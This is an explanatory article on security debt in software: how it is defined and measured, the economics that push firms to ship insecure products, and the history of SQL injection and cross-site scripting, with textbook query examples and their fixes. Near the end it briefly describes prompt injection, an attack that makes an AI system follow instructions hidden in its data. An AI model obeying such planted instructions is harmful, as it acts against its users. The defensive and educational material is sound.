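# Security debt in fast-commercialized software and what it predicts for AI agents

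## What is security debt, and how is it measured?

Security debt is the security flaws left in a software product because its maker put off fixing them, together with the growing cost of leaving them there. The term compares this to borrowing, because a company that ships a product before it is sound gains time now and has to deal with the flaws later. The two main questions are whether software that companies sell in a hurry stays insecure for years afterwards, and whether AI agents, which companies put into wide use in 2025 and 2026, are building up the same debt.

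### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit. *Security Debt in Practice* (Boufaied, Ghaleb and Masood, 2025) notes that the flaw may be in the design or the code, and that an attacker can use it to read or alter data or to stop the system from working. An exploit is the technique or program an attacker uses to do this. A patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability, but it protects only the systems on which someone installs it. ISACA, a professional association for information systems auditors, gives the standard example, the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax. Equifax had received alerts about a flaw in Apache Struts, a toolkit for building web applications, but never applied the available patch. Attackers took the personal data of more than 140 million people, and the breach cost the company at least $575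 million.

A default is the setting a product has unless someone changes it. Many owners never do, so an unsafe default can expose every unit sold. Least privilege means giving each user or program only the access its task needs. If a program that prints invoices can read only invoices, an attacker who hijacks it cannot use it to access the payroll.

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, connected to tools that let it act, for example by sending an email, running code or changing a file. It can take many such steps without a person approving each one, so the access its user grants it sets the limit on the harm it can do.

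### From technical debt to security debt

The American programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the debt metaphor in 1992, in a paper about WyCash, a program for managing investment portfolios. He wanted to explain why his team kept rewriting the program as they learned more about what it had to do. In a talk transcribed on C2 Wiki's *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, he recalls wanting the code to look as if the team had known what they were doing all along. So the debt he described did not come from carelessness. "A little debt speeds development so long as it is paid back promptly," Cunningham wrote, in a passage that Geer and Wysopal (2013) quote in *Security Debt*. If nobody does the rewrite, every minute spent working around poor code counts as interest.

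Security specialists took up the phrase within about a decade. Tackett (2005), in *Technical Debt*, a post on a security company's blog, asked how an auditor might measure a firm's "security debt". Jarrett House North's *Technical Debt part II* (2008), another blog post, applied the idea to Art of the Mix, a website for sharing music mixes. Its developer had not protected it against SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into an application runs as a database command. Attackers filled the site with malware until the Firefox browser blocked it, which the blogger called a kind of bankruptcy. More recently, Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues (2026), in *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems*, reviewed 60 studies and identified 31 types of technical debt in AI systems, which they linked to 12 security vulnerabilities. They found that much of this debt stays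 hidden until something fails.

Security debt fits the older concept of technical debt poorly in one respect. *Reframing Technical Debt* (Avgeriou, Ozkaya and colleagues, 2025) keeps a consensus definition under which technical debt affects only a system's internal qualities, mainly how easily its developers can maintain and change it. But a vulnerability can harm anyone whose data the system holds, at a time an attacker chooses.

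### Principal and interest

In ordinary technical debt, the principal is the current cost of building a better solution, and the interest is the extra cost of slower work and further defects until it is built. In security debt, the principal is the cost of fixing the flaw, and the interest is the expected loss from attacks while the flaw remains plus the increase in the cost of the fix over time.

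The first attempt to put dollars on this mixed the two up. Chris Wysopal, chief technology officer of the software-testing company Veracode, proposed in Veracode's *A Financial Model for Application Security Debt* (2011) to define the debt as expected loss, meaning the likelihood of a breach multiplied by its cost. His example was a financial firm with 100,000 customer records in an important application. Surveys suggested a 15.5% chance that SQL injection would cause a breach there within a year, at $248 a record, so:

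0.155 × $248 × 100,000 = $3,844,000

*Fixes to Wysopal's Application Security Debt Metric* (2011), a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, objected that Wysopal's metric measures the interest on the debt. The principal depends on what managers will decide to repair, and the blogger thought it fairly easy to estimate. Suppose a project cost $1 million, and there is a 5% chance that managers fix nothing, an 80% chance that they make minor fixes costing $100,000, and a 15% chance that they choose a substantial rewrite costing $500,000. The expected principal is then $80,000 + $75,000 = $155,000.

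Interest is much harder to measure. If the expected losses from each flaw simply added up, an application with five SQL injection flaws would carry almost four times the risk of one with a single SQL injection flaw and four of a rarer kind ($19.2 million against $5.1 million). But an attacker needs only one way in. Wysopal left open how to adjust his baseline for the number of flaws in an application, and nobody has settled the question. Where the application sits in a network, and what an attacker can reach from it, may matter more than the number of flaws.

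The second part of the interest, which gets less attention, is that repairs become harder over time. Other software comes to depend on the flawed part, so fixing it can break that software. Geer and Wysopal describe installed bases so large that nobody can replace them. Makers can only add protective software on top, which gives attackers more code to attack. An engineer interviewed for Kruke's *Security Debt in Practice* (2022) thought that bugs from moving old data to a newer encryption method were more likely to cause harm than attacks on the old method, and the team did not move the data.

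### Two definitions and what they leave out

Kruke's thesis also gives the most careful academic definition. Based on interviews with 26 practitioners at one company, it defines security debt as "a set of design or implementation solutions" that hinder, or could hinder, a system in reaching its security goal. Ruohonen, Abdullahi and Tiwari (2025) quote a later version of this definition in *Vulnerability Patching Across Software Products and Software Components*, a study of the software company Red Hat, but say the concept is still not well defined.

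The definition usefully covers designs as well as coding mistakes, and it allows for goals that change. One of Kruke's interviewees cited TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Version 1.2 was not a vulnerability, but once version 1.3 came out, everyone still on 1.2 had a gap to close. However, the definition includes nothing to count, and it makes the debt depend on the goal, so a firm with low security goals has little debt. Kruke also excludes any vulnerability for which no solution exists, because there is nothing better to move to. On that reading, a company could knowingly sell a product with a dangerous flaw that nobody can remove and have no security debt at all. That seems too lenient, since the company could have waited or sold a product that did less.

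Veracode defines security debt as known vulnerabilities that have gone unresolved for more than a year. This is easy to count, which is why Veracode's figures circulate so widely. But the one-year cutoff is arbitrary, since it includes a trivial flaw known for thirteen months and excludes a severe one known for eleven. The year also starts only once someone has found the flaw.

Measures of security debt miss most design flaws. A payroll program might be designed to let any clerk approve their own pay rise. An automated scanner, which searches for known patterns of error, would have nothing to flag because the code does exactly what its programmers intended. Wysopal conceded in Veracode's 2011 post that only people could find such flaws, by expensive manual analysis. Avgeriou and colleagues likewise warn that code scanners give a limited view unless someone also examines the architecture.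 In *A Taxonomy for Understanding the Security Technical Debts in Blockchain-Based Systems*, a study of design choices, Ahmadjee and Bahsoon (2019) consider unintentional debt worse than deliberate debt because nobody sees it, so it keeps accumulating.

### Counting the backlog

For flaws that scanners do find, the arithmetic is simple:

next month's backlog = this month's backlog + flaws found − flaws fixed

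A hypothetical company that finds 100 flaws a month and fixes 80 adds 20 to its backlog each month. If it started with no backlog, it would have 240 open flaws after a year and 1,200 after five. Fixing 20 more a month from then on would stop the growth but leave the backlog at 1,200.

The largest body of real figures comes from Veracode's *2026 State of Software Security* (2026), which covers 1.6 million applications.

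| Veracode's measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations with security debt | 74% | 82% |
| Organisations with critical security debt | 50% | 60% |
| Applications with security debt | 42% | 49% |
| Applications with any flaw | 80% | 78% |
| Time until half of all flaws are fixed | 252 days | 243 days |

Critical debt means year-old flaws that are both severe and likely to attract an exploit. Veracode reports that 60% of all organisations, not just those with security debt, have critical debt, which means nearly three in four of the indebted organisations do. The Cyentia Institute, the research firm that analysed the data, also describes the 60% as a share of all organisations in its own summary.

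The table shows debt rising even though fewer applications have flaws and repairs are slightly quicker. Part of the reason is which flaws get fixed. Veracode puts the median organisation's capacity at about 10% of its flaws a month. If the invented company fixed 10% of its open flaws each month while still finding 100 new ones, its backlog would level off near 1,000, where monthly fixes would equal new flaws. A flat repair rate alone therefore cannot keep a backlog growing. Either more flaws must arrive, or developers must be passing over some of them. Veracode's own curve suggests the second. At a steady pace, a half-life of 243 days would leave about 35% of flaws open after one year, 12% after two and fewer than 1% after five. Veracode found 42%, 28% and 10%, so a flaw that survives its first year has a good chance of surviving several more.

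These figures come from applications that organisations ran through Veracode's commercial platform, so the sample is largely its customers, and Veracode sells tools for the problem it measures. Firms that pay for testing may be more careful than most, in which case the figures understate the problem, or they may have more old software than most, in which case the figures overstate it. Better testing also inflates the figures, because a company that starts looking harder will record more debt without having become any less secure. Veracode lists wider scanning among the reasons for the increase. All 141.3 million raw findings came from automated scans, so they would not include the payroll flaw above. The analysts also had to remove false repairs from the data. Some developers had scanned the wrong folders, and when they then scanned the right ones, thousands of flaws appeared to vanish in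 a day.

Another approach is to look for security debt that programmers admit to. In *What Can Self-Admitted Technical Debt Tell Us About Security?*, Díaz Ferreyra, Shahin and colleagues (2024) took 8,812 notes in which open-source developers admitted to a shortcut, searched them for security terms and read the 546 that remained. Of these, 201 pointed to a security weakness. Such notes can reveal deliberate compromises that a scanner would miss, but only where somebody wrote them down. Many of the 222 developers surveyed for the study recognised that the notes might also help attackers.

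Ruohonen and colleagues used patches as their indicator of security debt. Red Hat fixed vulnerabilities in 466 products and 5,847 software components in 2024, and the numbers have risen since 1999, with some signs of levelling off. Patches are an awkward measure of debt because each one reduces it, so a company that never patched anything would appear to have none. ISACA proposes an index that combines the severity of each issue, how long it has been open and how fast similar ones appear. Each organisation sets its own scoring criteria, so the index can be used to track one organisation over time but not to compare organisations.

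### Where the metaphor fails

Unlike a financial debt, security debt has no lender who agrees to the loan, can refuse to extend it and sends a statement of what the borrower owes. Geer and Wysopal suggest thinking of it as a promissory note bought by an enemy, who can demand payment at the worst possible moment. Security debt also has no agreed rate of interest. Geer and Wysopal saw several competing models and no way to choose between them. They observed that software vendors in effect set the rate at zero, through licence terms that disclaim responsibility and that courts have tended to uphold.

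The greatest difference is in who pays. Tackett complained in 2005 that the penalty falls on partners and customers and never on the people who chose to leave a system insecure. In 2011, Wysopal made much the same point about his own industry, saying that a vendor with no breach costs has passed most of its security debt to its customers. Tackett's "never" is too strong, since Equifax did pay for its breach, but the 140 million people whose data it lost had no say in when it patched its servers. Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on people other than those whose decision caused it. A company that can pass on the interest on its security debt has much less reason to repay it.

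## Why do firms ship software they know to be insecure?

The ability to push costs onto others is one of several incentives that work against security. *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), by the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson, brought these incentives together and argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology does. The paper helped start the field of security economics.

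### The race to be first

Anderson began with three features of markets for information technology. The first is the network effect, which means that a product's value often depends on how many other people use it. A telephone, for example, is useless if nobody else has one. The second is that software has high fixed costs and very low marginal costs. The first copy may cost millions to make and the next almost nothing, so the firm with the most customers has the lowest average cost per copy. The third is lock-in, which means that customers find it expensive to change products because they have to convert files, retrain staff and replace other software that works with the old product.

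Software markets tend towards a single dominant firm, so early customers are worth far more than they pay at first. One result in network economics is that the value of a firm's customer base should equal what it would cost all those customers to switch to a competitor. If a million customers would each have to spend $200 to leave a product, the base is worth about $200 million. A firm that delayed its launch by six months to remove security flaws could lose that base to a less careful rival, and could win the customers back only if the extra security was worth more than $200 to each of them.

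Critics associated Microsoft with the attitude "ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3". Anderson thought this policy perfectly rational in many markets with network effects, though cynics blamed the character of Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder. Anderson's argument is weaker where customers can switch cheaply, because a late but better product can still win and delay costs only the sales missed in the meantime. Anderson acknowledged that economists dispute parts of the theory.

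The race affects what goes into the product as well as when it ships. The maker of an operating system has to attract developers, because users go where the programs are. Once developers expected the PC to outsell Apple's Mac, they wrote for the PC first, and the growing choice of programs drew more buyers to it. Strict security controls would have made those developers' work harder, so Windows 95 and 98 had little security. Windows NT could restrict what each program did, but developers could easily bypass the restrictions, and most programs ran with an administrator's full powers rather than the least privilege they needed. Anderson and Moore, in *Information Security Economics* (2007), added that makers tend to strengthen security once they dominate a market, in ways that lock customers in more tightly. By then many programs may depend on the lax design, which makes the debt harder to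 repay.

### Buyers who cannot see what they are buying

Competition might still favour secure products if buyers could recognise them. Anderson borrowed an example from the economist George Akerlof to show what happens when they cannot. Sellers in a used-car market have 100 good cars, worth $3,000 each, and 100 bad ones, worth $1,000 each. The sellers know which are which, but the buyers do not, so a buyer has an even chance of getting either and will pay at most the average:

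0.5 × $3,000 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $2,000

No owner of a good car will sell at that price, so only bad cars stay on the market. Buyers realise this, and the price drops to $1,000. Good cars go unsold, even though some buyers would have paid $3,000 for one they knew to be good.

Suppose two companies sell accounting programs, and one program cost more to make because its developers spent an extra year on security. Both companies advertise their programs as secure. If buyers cannot check, the careful company cannot charge more, so it has good reason to skip the extra year next time.

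Vendors increasingly know how insecure their software is, whereas Anderson and Moore considered some software worse than the used-car market because "even the vendor does not know" how secure it is. *After Cheap Discovery* (Sistany, 2026) argues that automated tools now find so many flaws that a company will often record a flaw, rate its severity and ship the product anyway. Sistany proposes measuring this by remediation coverage, the share of confirmed flaws that a company has removed by the time of release. A company that confirms 100 flaws and fixes 60 has 60% coverage, and ships 40 flaws that it knows about but its customers don't.

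Those 40 are probably worse than average, because developers fix the easiest flaws first. The harder ones are often mistakes in a system's architecture, such as two services that trust each other when they should not, and these can be very useful to an attacker. Sistany acknowledges that some flaws attackers prize are easy to fix, and has no measurements because nobody yet measures coverage at the point of release.

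Independent testers have incentives that can work against buyers. Under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying product security, the vendor pays the evaluator. Anderson thought this encouraged vendors to shop around for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. He had worked on about half a dozen disputed cases and found the scheme unsatisfactory in all of them. A product can also be certified despite flaws the evaluators know about, provided that only an attacker above the certified level of ability could exploit them. Sistany notes that this judgement depends partly on how much time and expertise an attack takes. AI is reducing both, but nobody revises certificates for that reason.

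Some evidence suggests that buyers would pay for security if they could see it. In an experiment described in *What is security worth to consumers?*, people said they would pay more for internet-connected products with better security, and for some products the amount was higher if they had first read about security. They did not have to spend any money, so the true demand may be smaller.

### Costs that fall on other people

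Well-informed buyers would still pay too little for security where an attack harms somebody else. In early 2000, attackers used large numbers of hijacked computers to flood well-known websites with traffic. The economist Hal Varian observed that people might happily spend $100 on anti-virus software to protect themselves, but hardly $1 to stop attackers using their computers against Amazon or Microsoft. If 100,000 hijacked computers did $2 million of damage, or $20 each, and cleaning a computer cost $5, then cleaning them all would cost $500,000 and prevent $2 million of damage, but no owner would gain anything by paying the $5. The same problem appeared in 2016 with the Mirai botnet, a large group of hijacked cameras and other connected devices.

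Varian proposed that network operators should pay for attack traffic from their networks, since they can put pressure on their users. He may have been too pessimistic about those users. US home users surveyed for *Are home internet users willing to pay ISPs for improvements in cyber security?* said they would accept higher prices, compulsory training and service interruptions in return for lower risks, including the risk that their own insecurity would affect others. A software maker also has little financial reason to protect strangers, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) extends this argument to AI developers.

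Liability can put the cost of a harm on whoever is able to prevent it. Anderson's evidence came from cash machines. In the United States, when a customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. US banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security. This puzzled Anderson until Varian suggested in 2000 that the cause was moral hazard, in which people who do not bear a loss take less care to prevent it.

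Other differences between the countries' banks could explain the result, but the comparison is still evidence against the idea that insecurity comes mainly from spending too little. Software vendors whose licences disclaim all responsibility are in much the same position as the British banks were, though some governments have since changed the rules.

### Finding bugs one at a time

A firm might plan to ship early and clear the security debt later by finding and fixing bugs. Anderson used an invented example to show why this is slow. A large product has 1 million bugs, and each takes an average of 1 billion hours of testing to find, so testing finds about one bug every 1,000 hours. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one bug, while a defender with the source code, dozens of experts and 10 million hours of testing a year finds about 10,000, or 1% of the total.

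The attacker needs only one bug, and the chance that the defender has already found it is 10,000 in 1 million, or 1%. Anderson's paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, both ten times too high on his own figures, so his case is stronger than he claimed. After ten years the defender has found about 95,000 bugs and the attacker about ten, of which the defender probably knows at most one. The defender would need 69 years to have an even chance of finding any particular bug.

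Anderson considered three things that might improve the defender's odds. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs affect security. The attacker then needs 100,000 hours to find one, which a hundred volunteers could supply, and this is still far less than the defender's effort. Second, one change sometimes removes many bugs at once. For example, a new compiler (the program that translates source code into machine instructions) might remove many memory errors of a common type. Third, the maker can keep the security-critical part of the system small enough to check thoroughly, but this makes work harder for the application developers it wants to attract.

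The example assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find, which is doubtful. If some are easier, attackers and defenders will tend to find the same ones, which makes the defender's work much more effective. Andy Ozment found signs of this in FreeBSD, an open-source operating system, where different people were likely to discover the same vulnerabilities. Anderson and Moore report that he and Stuart Schechter also found that new disclosures in its unchanged core code became less frequent over six years. Ozment concluded that software, like wine, improves with age. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of the browsers Chromium and Firefox, likewise found that discovering and patching vulnerabilities made them harder for attackers to find.

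So bug-hunting reduces security debt, at least in old code that changes little and in products whose makers reward outsiders for reporting flaws. A young product that adds features every month may gain flaws as fast as its testers remove them.

### How much insecurity is efficient?

A firm should not try to remove every flaw, because removing some of them would cost more than the harm they could do. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, built a widely used model of how much to spend. Let v be the chance that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra on security, and L the loss from a successful attack multiplied by the likelihood that someone attacks. If the firm spends an extra z, the chance of success falls to S(z, v), and the net benefit is:

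[v − S(z, v)] × L − z

The firm should keep spending until another dollar reduces its expected loss by exactly one dollar. In the simplest formula that Gordon and Loeb studied, S = v ÷ (1 + αz), where α measures how productive the spending is. With their values of α = 0.00001 and L = $400,000, the best choices are:

| Chance of success with no extra spending | Expected loss with no extra spending | Best extra spending | Chance of success afterwards |
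|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $100,000 | $0 | 25% |
| 50% | $200,000 | $41,421 | 35% |
| 100% | $400,000 | $100,000 | 50% |

A firm with an expected loss of $100,000 should spend nothing, because even the first dollar saves it no more than a dollar. A firm in the middle row should knowingly leave attackers a 35% chance of success. In both families of formulas that Gordon and Loeb examined, the best spending never exceeds about 37% (1/e) of the expected loss. In one family, only moderately vulnerable systems are worth protecting, because a very vulnerable one may cost too much to defend.

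Gordon and Loeb's 37% ceiling depends on the formulas they used, and they left open whether it holds more generally. Shostack + Friends' *Cost-Benefits, Incentives, and Knowing What to Do* (2006) pointed to a paper in which Jan Willemson challenged the ceiling.

A bigger problem is that L includes only the firm's own losses. If an attack on the firm in the middle row also cost its customers $1.2 million, the total loss would be $1.6 million, and the best amount to spend under the same formula would be $182,843. That is more than four times what the firm would choose based on its own losses, and it would cut the attacker's chance of success from 35% to 18%. The model also covers a single period, so it leaves out the advantage of being first, on which much of Anderson's argument depends.

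*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2003) models the timing of software releases and fixes. Writing a patch costs about the same however many customers receive it. A $1 million fix costs $100 per customer for a firm with 10,000 customers and $1 per customer for a firm with a million. A carmaker does not get this saving because it must repair each car. A software firm therefore benefits from releasing a buggier product early and fixing it once the market has grown.

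In that paper and in the 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later*, a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, because users gain from having even a flawed product sooner. When the 2003 paper adds a competitor, the firm whose product offers customers more value enters earlier and with more bugs than a monopolist would, then spends more on patches. In this model, a buggy first version can therefore be a sign that the firm's product is more valuable than its competitor's.

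Two findings weaken the case for fixing later. Sistany points out that a repair becomes more expensive after release, since the maker has to adapt it to every supported version, schedule it and persuade customers to upgrade. Customers also have to install it, and many are slow to do so. *Upgraded software and embedded improvements* (Murciano-Goroff, Zhuo and Greenstein, 2023) tracked the software that ran the websites of more than 150,000 medium and large US organisations between 2000 and 2018. Nearly 76% of the firms analysed went at least six months without installing an available update that fixed a severe vulnerability. The updates were free, and firms did not install them faster on learning that they fixed severe flaws. Firms that hosted their websites on cloud platforms tended to be quicker. When customers behave this way, the vendor still benefits from releasing early, but many of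 the promised repairs never reach the people at risk.

### Do competition and haste make software less secure?

If the race for customers causes insecurity, we might expect more competition to make vendors less careful. Tests so far have mostly measured how fast vendors patch, and their results conflict. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* (Arora, Forman et al., 2010) used data from 2000 to 2003 to compare vendors whose products shared the same flaw. It found that competition from both direct rivals and vendors in other markets led vendors to patch sooner.

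For web browsers, Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, found the reverse. Across 586 vulnerabilities from 2007 to 2016, vendors patched faster when fewer firms shared the market, although the benefit shrank when one firm was too dominant. Jo's published version (2024), which covers patches from 2009 to 2018, has the same result. Jo's explanation starts from the fact that browsers are free, so vendors compete on quality alone. In a model with n identical firms, each firm's best level of security is proportional to:

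√(n − 1) ÷ n

A firm's incentive to secure its software is 0 for a monopolist, 0.50 for each of two firms, 0.47 for each of three and 0.43 for each of four. A monopolist gains nothing from security because its users have no competitor to switch to. Two rivals can each win many users from the other, but this gain shrinks as more firms divide the market. Loyal users, who never switch, reduce every firm's incentive.

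These studies measure competition differently, and neither can show how many flaws a vendor originally shipped. Jo's result for dominant firms still fits Anderson's argument, because a firm whose users are unlikely to leave has less reason to hurry.

*Time Pressure in Software Engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2019) reviewed 102 papers, and most of the high-quality studies reported that developers under time pressure produced more but that quality fell. In one study of distributed projects, the expected number of defects was 47% higher under the most pressure than under the least. But a comparison of rushed and ordinary projects at another company found no significant difference in defects. In an experiment on manual testing, pressured testers found fewer defects each but more per hour, and the researchers estimated that several of them together could match unhurried testers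 with 59% less effort. All these studies count defects in general. Haste may increase security flaws more than other defects, because users will complain about a missing feature but are unlikely to notice a missing security check.

The closest test of how release speed affects security comes from Firefox, after Mozilla moved to a new release every six weeks. *Moving Targets* (Clark, Collis and colleagues, 2014) compared these versions with slower, extended releases built from the same code. The rapid releases did not have higher rates of vulnerability, and attackers needed time to learn the new code before they could exploit it. One possible reason, given in *Rapid releases and security*, a blog post about the change, is that frequent releases put developers under less pressure to rush in half-finished features before a deadline. However, Firefox was already an established browser, and its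 developers could lose little by holding a feature back for six weeks. A company trying to launch before its rivals has more to lose by waiting.

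## How did early web applications fill up with injection flaws?

In the late 1990s, companies hurried to connect their products to the web because delay was costly, and they often used staff who had never written a program for strangers to use. In *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*, published in the online hacker magazine *Phrack*, the pseudonymous researcher rain.forest.puppy (1998) complained that every kind of software now had to be "web-enabled" and that many makers were bundling inferior web servers with their products. The article also contains the first public description of SQL injection.

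### How programmers built the first web applications

The earliest websites were collections of fixed pages. A web application instead builds each page when a visitor asks for it. The visitor fills in a form, a script on the server turns the input into a database command, and the script puts the results in a page. The command is text written in SQL, and the page is text written in HTML. The easiest way to write either is to insert the visitor's input into fixed text.

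Beginners learned from tutorials to put visitors' input directly into the text of database commands, because it took one line and worked at the first attempt. PHP, a free scripting language popular with newcomers, encouraged this. Its standard functions for MySQL, the free database that many PHP sites used, accepted only a complete command as a single piece of text, so programmers using them could not send the input separately.

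Another early default, register_globals, automatically turned every value in a submitted form or web address into a variable in the script. A form field named "author" became a variable named "author". Visitors could also set variables the programmer never meant to expose, such as one recording whether they had logged in. PHP's developers switched this default off in 2002, but by then many scripts relied on it.

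### One query, written two ways

Suppose a library's website lets visitors search the catalogue by author. The script holds a command with a gap in it, and a visitor who types Austen completes it like this:

```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Austen'
```

The quotation marks show the database where the name begins and ends. A visitor who types O'Brien gets an error, because the apostrophe ends the name after the O and the rest makes no sense as SQL. Another visitor types `Austen' OR author = 'Eliot`, and the command becomes:

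```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = 'Austen' OR author = 'Eliot'
```

The database now lists books by both authors because the visitor added a second condition to the programmer's command. This does no harm in a public catalogue, but if the table held medical records, a visitor could choose whose records to see by rewriting the condition.

A parameterised query fixes the structure of the command before the input arrives:

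```
SELECT title FROM books WHERE author = ?
```

The script sends this first, and the database works out that it has one table to search and one condition to check. The script then sends the value that the question mark stands for. With the same input as before, the database looks for an author whose whole name is `Austen' OR author = 'Eliot` and finds none. A search for O'Brien also works. This removes the flaw because the database finishes interpreting the command before it receives the input, so no input can become part of the command.

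With this method, a question mark can stand for a value but not for the name of a table or column. If visitors can choose which column to sort by, the script still has to put that name into the command, so it must first check the name against a list of permitted names.

The older remedy was escaping, which means marking each special character so that the database treats it as ordinary text. Escaping works if programmers do it correctly everywhere. Suppose an application has 200 queries, and its programmers escape each one correctly 99% of the time. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all 200 are correct is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%.

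PHP had a default setting called magic quotes, which was meant to escape input automatically by putting a backslash before every quotation mark a visitor sent. This failed on some databases because they did not treat the backslash as an escape. Magic quotes also gave no protection where a query expected a number, since numbers have no quotation marks around them, and it left names like O\'Brien in people's records. PHP's developers removed the feature in 2012.

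### The same error in a page

Cross-site scripting (XSS) is the same mistake in a web page. Say the library's results page begins with "Results for" and then repeats the search. If a visitor types `<b>Austen</b>` and the script copies it straight in, the name appears in bold, because `<b>` is the HTML tag for bold type. Another tag marks a program, and a browser runs any program it finds in a page with the site's own access.

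Unlike SQL injection, which attacks a site's database, XSS attacks its visitors. It becomes dangerous when one person's input ends up in another person's page, for example through a comment or a link. The victim's browser then runs the attacker's program, which can read what the victim sees on that site or act in the victim's name.

CERT/CC's *Understanding Malicious Content Mitigation for Web Developers*, a guide from the US centre that coordinated responses to internet security problems, traces cross-site scripting (XSS) to pages that contain both text and markup. The remedy is to encode the input, so that `<` becomes `&lt;`, which the browser displays as a character instead of reading as the start of a tag. But the correct encoding depends on where the input goes, because ordinary text, links and scripts each have different special characters. Programmers therefore have more ways to make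 mistakes when preventing XSS than when preventing SQL injection, where one method covers nearly every query.

### From the first warnings to the large breaches

*NT ODBC Remote Compromise*, an early advisory by Astley and Rain Forest Puppy, traced SQL injection to programs that fail to quote special characters correctly, which lets an attacker interfere with the query. It also showed how an attacker could go from a badly quoted query to control of the whole computer, because Microsoft's web server ran database commands with full system privileges and one of Microsoft's database engines allowed operating system commands inside a query. The damage would have been much smaller if the server had run database commands with only the privileges they needed.

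On 2 February 2000, CERT/CC and four US government bodies issued an official warning about cross-site scripting, *CERT Advisory CA-2000-02 Malicious HTML Tags Embedded in Client Web Requests* (2000). Every site that built pages from unchecked input had its own copies of the flaw, so no single patch could have fixed them all. Some journalists took it for a single bug that would soon be patched, and two days after the advisory Hollebeek (2000) corrected them on a security mailing list in *recent 'cross site scripting' CERT advisory*. In the same week, rain forest puppy (2000), in *How I hacked PacketStorm*, explained how he had used SQL injection against the forum software of a well-known security website, and included a section on the solution.

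By early 2000, the security mailing lists had described both flaws and their remedies, but most companies and ordinary web developers did not follow those lists. The Open Web Application Security Project (OWASP), a volunteer group, tried to reach these groups with a list of the ten most critical web application flaws, which Williams (2003) announced in *OWASP Identifies Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Vulnerabilities*. The list, as Frank (2003) reposted it in *UOTD*, ranked cross-site scripting fourth and command injection, which includes SQL injection, sixth.

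The attacks of the following years were much larger. In 2005, a 19-year-old used cross-site scripting on the social network MySpace to make each visitor's profile copy his program, which spread to more than a million profiles within a day. In 2009, US prosecutors charged Albert Gonzalez with using SQL injection to steal more than 130 million payment card numbers from companies including the card processor Heartland. In 2013, after a decade of publicity about the flaw, OWASP's revised list ranked injection as the top risk, based on data that eWEEK (2013) described as covering more than 500,000 vulnerabilities.

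In 2015, attackers used SQL injection to steal the data of about 157,000 customers of the British telecoms company TalkTalk. They got in through old web pages that TalkTalk had acquired when it bought another company's UK business in 2009. According to the UK's privacy regulator, which fined TalkTalk £400,000, the company did not know the vulnerable pages existed.

### Why the fix spread slowly

Java's standard database interface supported parameterised queries in 1997, a year before the *Phrack* article. But MySQL and PHP, the free tools that many beginners chose, gained proper support for them only in 2004. PHP also kept the old functions alongside the new ones until 2015, so a beginner could copy an example from an old tutorial and get a working page with no sign that anything was wrong.

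In the meantime, the main response was advice. In a guide quoted by Webster (2000) in *CERT.org*, CERT/CC told developers to check any data they inserted into a page for special characters. The OWASP list was downloaded thousands of times in its first year, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, recommended reading it, according to Curphey (2003) in *OWASP Survey 2003*. Such advice has to reach every new programmer, who then has to remember it at every query. Later frameworks and browsers provided safe defaults, which protect the work even of people who have never heard of the problem.

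Buyers did little to speed up the change, because someone choosing an online shop or a website designer could not tell a parameterised query from one built by joining strings, just as Akerlof's car buyers could not tell a good car from a bad one. Jeffrey Williams, who spoke for OWASP, told CRN in *Group Names Top Web Application Flaws* that flaws in web applications carried at least as much risk as flaws in networks but got much less attention. In ESJ's *Top Ten Web Application Weak Spots* (2003), he added that companies knew far too little about creating secure web applications. Williams ran a company that sold web application security, so he had a commercial interest in saying this, but the breaches support his claims.

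Old code was probably the largest obstacle to fixing injection flaws. Each site had its own scripts, so no single supplier could issue a patch for all of them. Someone had to find and rewrite each query, then test the page that depended on it, for a gain customers wouldn't notice. In TechRadar's *Why decades-old attacks still work, and why that should worry you*, an executive at the security company Wallarm argues that companies build new systems on top of old ones and inherit their flaws. He writes that developers expect the security team to catch mistakes, while the security team assumes the developers have written safe code.

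The US cybersecurity agency CISA blames the culture of software companies. In 2007 MITRE, the non-profit that runs the main catalogues of software flaws, published criteria for "unforgivable" vulnerabilities, meaning well-documented mistakes that are obvious and trivial to attack. Zorz (2026) reports in *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* that three of today's ten most common types of flaw already met those criteria two decades ago. CISA's explanation fits companies writing new code better than it fits a firm with thousands of inherited queries, whose problem is the cost of fixing them.

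### Is SQL injection now rare?

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (December 2025), David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), takes a more positive view of this history. He writes that SQL injection peaked around 2010 and, after a decade of breaches led to better defaults, is now "rarely seen in websites". He expects prompt injection, an attack that makes an AI system follow instructions hidden in its data, to be harder to fix.

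He gives no figures, and the date of the peak is hard to check because OWASP's rankings only order risks relative to one another. The direction of change is clearer. Acunetix, which sells web scanners, reported a minor fall in both SQL injection and XSS in its 2016 report and a slight further decline in SQL injection in its 2019 report. It later reported SQL injection on 8% of scanned sites in 2019 and 7% in 2020, and XSS on 25% in both years.

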